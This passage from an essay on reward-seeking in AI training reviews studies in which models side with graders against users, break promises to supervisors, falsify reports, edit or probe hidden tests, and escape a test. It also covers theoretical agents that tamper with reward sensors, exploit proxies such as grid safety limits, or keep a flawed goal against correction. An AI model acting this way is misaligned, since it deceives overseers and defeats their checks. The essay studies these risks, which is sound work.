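Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because it maximises reward by definition, but he denies that real training approaches AIXI in the limit. According to a note added in 2023, the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

According to Turner, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told an alignment workshop that trained policies would maximise reward, citing the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. Bengio still disagreed after receiving the essay. Olli Järviniemi, who had ranked the essay among the best of its year, later added that reward-seeking of various forms is very likely, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which hacked unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). Järviniemi still agrees that nobody can derive this from the definition of reinforcement learning.

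The trash robot had never heard of rewards when its training began, whereas a language model has already read a great deal about rewards, graders and exams. Some of the model's reasoning may therefore be about the grader from the start, and an update can strengthen that reasoning. Turner mentioned language models in 2022 as a case still to be analysed, and has since accepted that their prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely.

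Variety in the training tasks could also favour a general habit of considering what the grader will check. Suppose a model practises 1,000 kinds of task 100 times each. A habit that helps with only one kind can get at most 100 helpful updates, while the general habit could get up to 100,000. Turner acknowledges this possibility but points out that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. The two habits look the same as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants.

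### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

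Telling the model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the claim, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore train the model to believe the claim, using thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers that state it as fact.

In one case the invented fact concerns a choice of style in the programming language Python, where a programmer can build a list with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with a longer loop. One copy of the model trains on documents according to which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy trains on documents that say the opposite. The documents describe only what graders and users prefer and never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers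 calculate

gap = (rate of comprehensions if graders want them and users don't) − (rate if users want them and graders don't)

A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader wants over what users want. The test needs the two to conflict because, in early trials where they didn't, models that learned what one party wanted often inferred that other parties wanted it too, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please any of them.

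Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the model trained to please the user, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four versions of a model from OpenAI's o3 family, saved at different stages of a long run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late versions sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law more often than the early ones did. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties.

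A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. One set of documents says that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swaps the two. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

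| Version of the model | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it trained on any of these documents, which would make sense if it already assumed that the grader rewards completion. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

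Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b model and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had evidently learned something more general than how to edit them.

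*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, distinguishes the general tendency to seek reward from reward hacking, the use of a particular trick to raise the reward. A model can learn to skip difficult tests by habit without considering how its work is scored, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes that good behaviour is rewarded.

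These results count against the idea that training only builds habits about the task itself. In March 2026 researchers at OpenAI had already reported on models' reasoning about how people test and oversee them, and Højmark and colleagues note that this reasoning increased over the same o3 run. They also cite two findings by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

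But they don't settle the dispute with Turner. The model that broke its promise completed the task, so it didn't prefer reward to the task. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

One transcript comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asks a late version of the model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model returns 4. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the behaviour, so it isn't evidence of how common the behaviour is. Even here, the model tries to satisfy the grader, whereas an agent with a delusion box would overwrite the reward.

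The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a gap near zero in another model might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

In the formal models, reward affects behaviour because the agent receives it, but the late o3 version received no reward while deciding whether to keep its promise. It acted on a prediction of what a grader would reward, and could make that prediction wherever the situation resembled its training.

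### A goal in words and a grader in code

Much of the reinforcement learning of language models uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The prompt describes the goal in words, and the program determines the reward. Legg and Hutter treated explanation and reward as alternative ways of giving an agent a goal. Here the developer uses both, and the goal described in the prompt can differ from what the program rewards.

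Suppose the prompt asks for a repair to a faulty program, and the grader runs some tests on the result:

| Attempt | Does what the prompt asks | Passes the tests | Effect of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the fault as the tests expect | Yes | Yes | More likely |
| Repairs it but gives a function another name | Yes | No | Less likely |
| Recognises the tests and returns stored answers | No | Yes | More likely |
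| Leaves the fault in place | No | No | Less likely |

In the two middle rows, training works against the instruction. If eight attempts all repair the fault but only one happens to use the name that the tests expect, that one gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the average is 1/8. The update makes the rewarded attempt more likely, with a multiplier of 7/8, and makes the other seven correct attempts less likely, with a multiplier of −1/8 each. Over many such tasks, a model would get more reward by learning to guess what is in the tests.

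Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a strong statement of the goal in words can withstand this pressure. They trained the small model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments where cheating was possible, then measured how often it cheated on tasks whose tests contradict the written description, so that a model can pass them only by cheating. On one set of tasks, the cheating rate rose from 3 per cent before training to 38 per cent after it.

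Other copies were first trained in several stages on a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They still learned to cheat on programming tasks, and mixing in further rewards for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. On short writing tasks unlike those in the programming environments, these copies cheated less often than the original model. The rule therefore had some lasting effect, but it did not stop them from cheating on the kind of task where cheating had been rewarded.

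Khursheed and colleagues deliberately chose environments that allow cheating, but ordinary graders can also be badly wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of 500 programming tasks based on real software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and tests determine whether its repair counts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 tasks, which is about 16 per cent of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, since o3 regularly passed their tests.

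OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but soon withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, these tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading, because they come from real projects that nobody designed as tests. The firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change history. The grader therefore rejected some honest work and accepted some copied work.

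Both sets are used to test finished models, so the audits don't show how many training tasks have the same faults. But errors survived in both even though they are prominent public benchmarks, and OpenAI had helped create and check the first. Large collections of training tasks probably contain errors too.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human, in hours, when the model completes such tasks half the time. In June 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid programs in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It estimates the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending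 on how it scores attempts that involved cheating.

Models sometimes direct their efforts at the scoring itself. In August 2026, METR concluded that a group of OpenAI's agents who had broken out of a test seemed to be interested mainly in how the test's scorer worked.

### Rewards drawn from the world

Better tests would reduce such errors, but somebody would still have to decide in advance what a good answer looks like. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to rely less on this human judgement. They expect a new generation of agents to surpass human abilities by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. The rewards would come from measurable consequences in the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit could receive a reward based on the person's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor one based on exam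 results.

Rewards based on measured results can correct a grader's mistakes. A person who only reads a proposed medical treatment can reward only what sounds right, whereas a patient's recovery can show that an idea that seemed unpromising works. Silver and Sutton would also let users influence which measurements count toward the reward, so that users' feedback could correct a badly chosen one.

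Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make such agents obey people or care about them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. A present-day language model can understand a request to improve someone's fitness, including what the person left unsaid. A reward function has to turn the same request into a calculation. If it counts steps, attaching the step counter to a dog earns the same reward as exercise. Asking the user for feedback would catch this trick, but it would also make the reward depend on the user's impressions, which a capable agent can influence.

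The fitness tracker has the same tampering problem as Cohen's camera. A reward from the world has to pass through a sensor or a person before it reaches the optimiser, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the number the optimiser receives.

*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, supports using signals based on what actually happened. Its objection is a different one: experience contains much more than reward, and people learn a great deal from one another through language. A tutor whose pupil fails an exam could learn from the score alone that its lessons were poor. If the pupil explains that the lessons went too fast, the tutor also learns what to change.

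## Putting the goal inside the agent

An exam result or a step count passes through a channel that the agent's own actions can affect. A designer can avoid this channel by giving the agent its own utility function, over histories or over states of the world, so that the agent works out for itself how well it is doing. Proposals for doing this differ in what the function applies to and in how much the designer must know in advance.

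### Utility from histories

The smallest change to AIXI replaces the sum of rewards in an imagined future with u(a₁o₁…aₘoₘ), the utility of the whole history of actions and observations. The designer supplies u, and the percepts no longer need to contain rewards. Wyeth and Hutter list several early suggestions of this general kind, including a December 2012 forum post in which Alex Mennen proposed a utility-maximising variant of AIXI.

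In the Two Coins Game, u could be the number of rounds in which the guess matched the number of heads the agent saw. With fair coins, the agent would always guess 1. It would do so even if the machine paid only for wrong guesses, because its goal no longer depends on the money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, remarked that one can make AIXI optimise any function of its sense data, but not a quality of the outside world. In the coin game, u counts the heads the agent sees, which may differ from the heads on the table. If the agent can hold a picture of coins in front of its camera, it can make every guess appear correct, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box. Since u can also depend on actions, the designer could assign a value of 0 to any history in which the agent covers the camera. But this rules out only the tricks the designer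 has thought of and can recognise in a list of actions.

Wyeth and Hutter work out the general theory for utility functions that cover finite and infinite histories, with discounted reward as a special case. They are motivated partly by safety, since they consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received. They suggest that designers may want to specify the utility function as a separate module. Their continuity condition guarantees that the agent has a best policy, but doesn't guarantee that people will like that policy.

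Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting percepts at some point, and a designer who writes a general utility function also has to decide how to handle them. Suppose the history so far is worth 0.4, later events could bring the final value anywhere from 0.1 to 1, and one hypothesis predicts no further percepts. If this means that the agent dies, the designer has to decide what the short history is worth, perhaps 0.4. If it means only that the hypothesis is incomplete, anything might follow. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule for incomplete hypotheses that assumes the worst continuation, which gives 0.1 here.

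The two readings agree when later steps can add to the total or leave it unchanged but never reduce it, as in ordinary AIXI with rewards of 0 or more. They can disagree when every possible reward is positive. In the perilous environment, always taking the dangerous action is worth 2/3 if missing predictions mean death, but 4/3 under the pessimistic rule, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The pessimistic rule, though meant to be cautious, therefore favours the dangerous action over the safe one, which is worth 1. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

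The pessimistic rule has an advantage in computability. For suitable utility functions, a program can produce estimates that only rise and that approach the true value, although nobody can tell at any point how close they are. This works because longer computation uncovers longer predictions, and learning how a history continues can never make its worst case worse. On the death reading, a continuation with negative rewards can lower the value, so the estimates may have to fall again. The advantage doesn't make AIXI computable or directly improve the known ways of approximating it, since those need only estimates that eventually converge, whether from above or below.

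### Utility from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) tries to define the agent's goal in terms of the world that produces its observations. For example, he can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

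An agent built this way computes its utility in two steps. It first finds the most probable model of its environment, given its past actions and observations. It then applies the utility function to the internal states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the model, and z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states. The result still depends only on the history, so AIXI's formula could accommodate it. But the agent now uses the history as evidence about the world, and a history full of fake pictures is poor evidence.

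One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a coin that a machine tosses on every fourth step and leaves untouched in between. At each step the agent guesses what the coin will show at the next step, and a right guess is worth 1. The agent normally sees the coin, but it can switch to a fake picture it chooses. If it watches the coin, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 3.5/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the fake picture on, it no longer knows which side of the coin is up.

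| What the guess has to match | Watching the coin | Fake picture always on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The picture the agent sees | 0.875 | 1 |
| The coin in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent whose utility depends on the coin prefers to watch, because it can score well only by knowing the true state. It values watching only as a way to learn that state, so one look after each toss is enough, and it loses nothing by using the fake picture in between. Hibbard notes that if the environment is deterministic, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He supports the method with two small examples but offers no general proof.

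The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists. In Hibbard's scheme, the agent spends an initial period learning a model, then switches to its permanent goal. Until then, the goal consists of specifications that a program will later match to parts of the finished model. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the designer might supply his name, address and photographs. Hibbard assumes that good matching programs are available. He also says the approach is impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world.

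His other example shows how such a match can succeed. An agent sees two lights that go through a repeating sequence of seven steps. Two lights can form only four patterns, so the current pattern is not always enough to identify the step, and the simplest model contains a third variable that the agent never sees. The designer specifies the goal in terms of "the environment variable that is not observed". Exactly one variable fits this description, so the agent can pursue a goal about something it cannot see. The specification would fail if the model had two hidden variables or none.

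A wrong match can bring back the original problem. In the coin example, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", which should pick out the coin. If the matching program picks the picture instead, the agent will keep the fake picture on and score 1.

Larger models make the matching harder. A robot's model of a kitchen might put cups and bowls in one category, so a robot told to preserve the number of cups could break a cup and replace it with a bowl. The categories may also change as the robot learns, and Hibbard accepts that the match may then have to change too. Everitt and Hutter point out that writing a good utility function may be very hard if the designers can't read the agent's representation of the world, as with a neural network.

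### Reward as evidence about the goal

A designer who can't write down the right utility function could let the agent learn it. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this kind, called value learners. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what it has observed. The worth of a complete history h is then

Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

where the sum runs over the functions u in the pool. The designer supplies the pool and the rule for updating the probabilities. If two functions give a history 1 and 0, and the evidence in that history makes the first one 80 per cent likely, the history is worth 0.8.

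In what Everitt and Hutter call value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function of the principal who issues it. When the agent receives a reward r in a state s, it discards every utility function that assigns s a value other than r.

Surprisingly, this changes nothing by itself. All the remaining functions give the state a worth of r, so its expected worth is r, and the agent ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximiser would. Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows what goes wrong. The agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one, and it considers two utility functions:

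| Possible utility function | Starting probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can create evidence for an easier goal by losing on purpose and fixing its reward sensor at 1. In a lost position, a reward of 1 is consistent only with the function under which losing is good, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values the outcome at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

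Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways to predict the reward in a state. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r, taking any tampering into account. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives s the number r, judging by the agent's starting beliefs about utility functions. The agent may take an action only if

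B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action could lead. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent is certain of a reward of 1 in the lost position, but it gives only a 1/3 probability to the function on which that reward would be correct. The condition therefore forbids the action.

The condition still allows the agent to learn. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. In the same way, a permitted action leaves the agent's expected beliefs about the utility function where they started, while the reward that actually arrives can change them. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of a permitted action a reduces to

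V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The reward no longer appears. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, less than the neutral position's 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

Everitt and Hutter name two kinds of tampering that can still pass in the chess example: a sensor that always reports 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their own definition, though, these pass only in the neutral position, where an accurate sensor would also report 0. In the lost position, the swapped sensor reports 1 with probability 2/3, when the correct probability is 1/3.

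They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at the worst reward, or stuck at the best. The reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the best reward. With most settings, the consistency condition limited the other agent to states with accurate sensors.

The result depends on several assumptions:

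- The two predictions agree wherever the sensor is honest. The designer can try to arrange this by fitting the starting beliefs to situations known to be honest. In the simulation, which had ten possible utility functions, two well-chosen situations were enough.
- At least one action satisfies the condition.
- The sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. This is needed for the agent to learn the right function.
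- The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to future work.

Whether the agent tampers with its sensor also depends on which utility functions it considers possible. One possible function assigns high utility to any state in which the sensor shows a high number. This function fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensor is accurate, and it gives the agent a reason to tamper. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might have too little starting weight to do harm, but they don't prove it.

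Other kinds of evidence have the same weakness. An agent might infer a utility function from what people do, or ask them what it should do, but it could interfere with what it sees or hears, or influence the people themselves. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so agents should learn them statistically. To remove the incentive to make people easier to please, he proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, such as judging next year's world by this year's values. The agent would then gain nothing by manipulating next year's opinions, but it could also ignore people who have changed their minds for good reasons.

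### Changing and correcting an internal goal

Once the goal is inside the agent, a tester has to replace the agent's utility function to set a new task, because changing the rewards is no longer enough. A score then has to be defined for a goal as well as an environment, as in Goertzel's measure, which weights goals separately. A value learner is more flexible because changing the rewards gives it different evidence, but it can adopt only the goals in its pool.

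An internal goal can also refer to instructions from outside. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train language models to operate phone apps and include the instruction in what the agent observes, so the goal changes with the instruction. Their definition of reward leaves open whether the environment or the agent produces it. At present, a separate language model judges whether the agent has done what the instruction asked. In a test on 296 attempts, its verdicts matched human judgements in 90 per cent of the English tasks and 89 per cent of the Chinese ones.

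Beechey and colleagues eventually want the agent to learn to verify its own results, so that the judge's ability no longer limits what the agent can learn. They have not built this stage. Moving the judge inside the agent would not remove the judge's errors, and an agent that learns to judge its own work still needs some standard to learn from.

A mistake in the goal also becomes harder to correct. If the tea robot has a reward channel and its owner forgot to mention the cups, the owner can start deducting reward for broken ones. An agent with a fixed utility function has no reason to care about the deductions, and it has a reason to keep its current function. Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite itself will not change its utility function, provided that it discounts at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter its program, and that it makes a change only for a strict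 improvement. The agent assesses each proposed change with its current function, so if that function counts only cups of tea, a version that worked more slowly to protect the crockery would score lower.

Hibbard welcomes this result because an agent with a sound goal won't turn itself into one that prefers delusions. But the proof applies to any utility function, so an agent with a mistaken goal would keep it too. The proof also assumes that the environment has no access to the agent's program, so it doesn't rule out people replacing the function.

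A value learner can correct some mistakes, but Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. If every function in the pool ignores broken cups, no evidence will teach the robot to care about them. The agent must also be willing to learn. Everitt and Hutter consider a simpler design that always pursues its current best estimate of the utility function. This agent would try to avoid learning, because a future self with different beliefs would pursue the wrong goal according to its current estimate. Their own design instead judges each outcome by the beliefs the agent will have after receiving the evidence.

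### Approximate objectives and capable agents

All these methods leave the agent with an objective that may be only roughly right. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how accurate an objective must be before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that depend only on outcomes. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores highest on an approximate objective, or proxy. The designer's true preferences assign each outcome a number between −1 and 1.

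Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts without any knowledge of the world or of its designer's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images will do everything it can to produce the images that score highest, and may rearrange the world in the process. They assume that the second result is much worse by the designer's standards, so they set a safety threshold between the two results and call anything below it catastrophic.

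Their main theorem says how much information about the designer's true preferences the proxy must contain if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures the gap between the safety threshold t and a level c, which is what a capable agent achieves on average with an uninformed objective, plus half the standard deviation:

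D = t × log₂(t/c) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − c))

If t = 0.5 and c = 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If the agent had only a one-in-a-million chance, p, of bringing about any particular outcome, the proxy would need at least 4 million bits. D is divided by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy must identify enough of them for one to be within reach.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe objective is impractical. Marklund and colleagues base that claim on an estimate for an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, where an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. For D to reach a terabyte with t = 0.5, c would have to be about 2 to the power of minus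 16 trillion, which means an arbitrary objective would have to be extremely unlikely to lead to anything good.

The theorem also assumes that each outcome's true worth is independent of every other's, so knowing that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Real preferences have far more structure, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, and all the outcomes in a group have the same worth. Their argument that the bound stays large assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power stays on", because an agent could nearly always keep the power on somehow, even if it could rarely produce one exact set of logs. However, outcomes in such a broad group don't all have the same worth, because an agent might keep the power on by doing serious harm elsewhere. The amount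 of information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how far people's preferences can be summarised, which the theorem does not establish.

The grid example shows how an agent might exploit an approximate objective. Suppose it has to reduce outages and keep the software passing its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could ban each trick once it was known, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

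All of this holds whether the proxy is a reward program in the environment, a utility function in the agent, or a model trained on human choices. Protecting a sensor from tampering doesn't help if the sensor measures the wrong thing. An agent that correctly finds the number of outages in its model of the grid would still have a reason to loosen the safety limits.

Who writes the environment matters. Marklund and colleagues assume that once the designer's true preferences are known, the proxy contains no further information about which environment the agent will face. Legg and Hutter's tester writes the environment and the reward rule together, so the tester can know every outcome the rule has to cover. A one-line rule is enough for the Two Coins Game, for example.

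Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent pursues it only moderately. Their modified agent gives up some of its proxy score to stay close to the harmless policies that require no knowledge. If some of those policies are better than others, then for any amount of information above zero there is a proxy and a degree of restraint that together beat the harmless starting level. The theorem gives no method for finding the right degree of restraint. Developers already use related methods when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or stop training early.

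The theorems also allow objectives that change while the agent works. The designer could correct the agent after seeing what it does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues expect this to reduce how much the designer must specify at the start, but have not analysed it. They also leave open what happens when developers train a model with reinforcement learning and then deploy it with fixed weights. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximise any objective, though it might behave as if it did.
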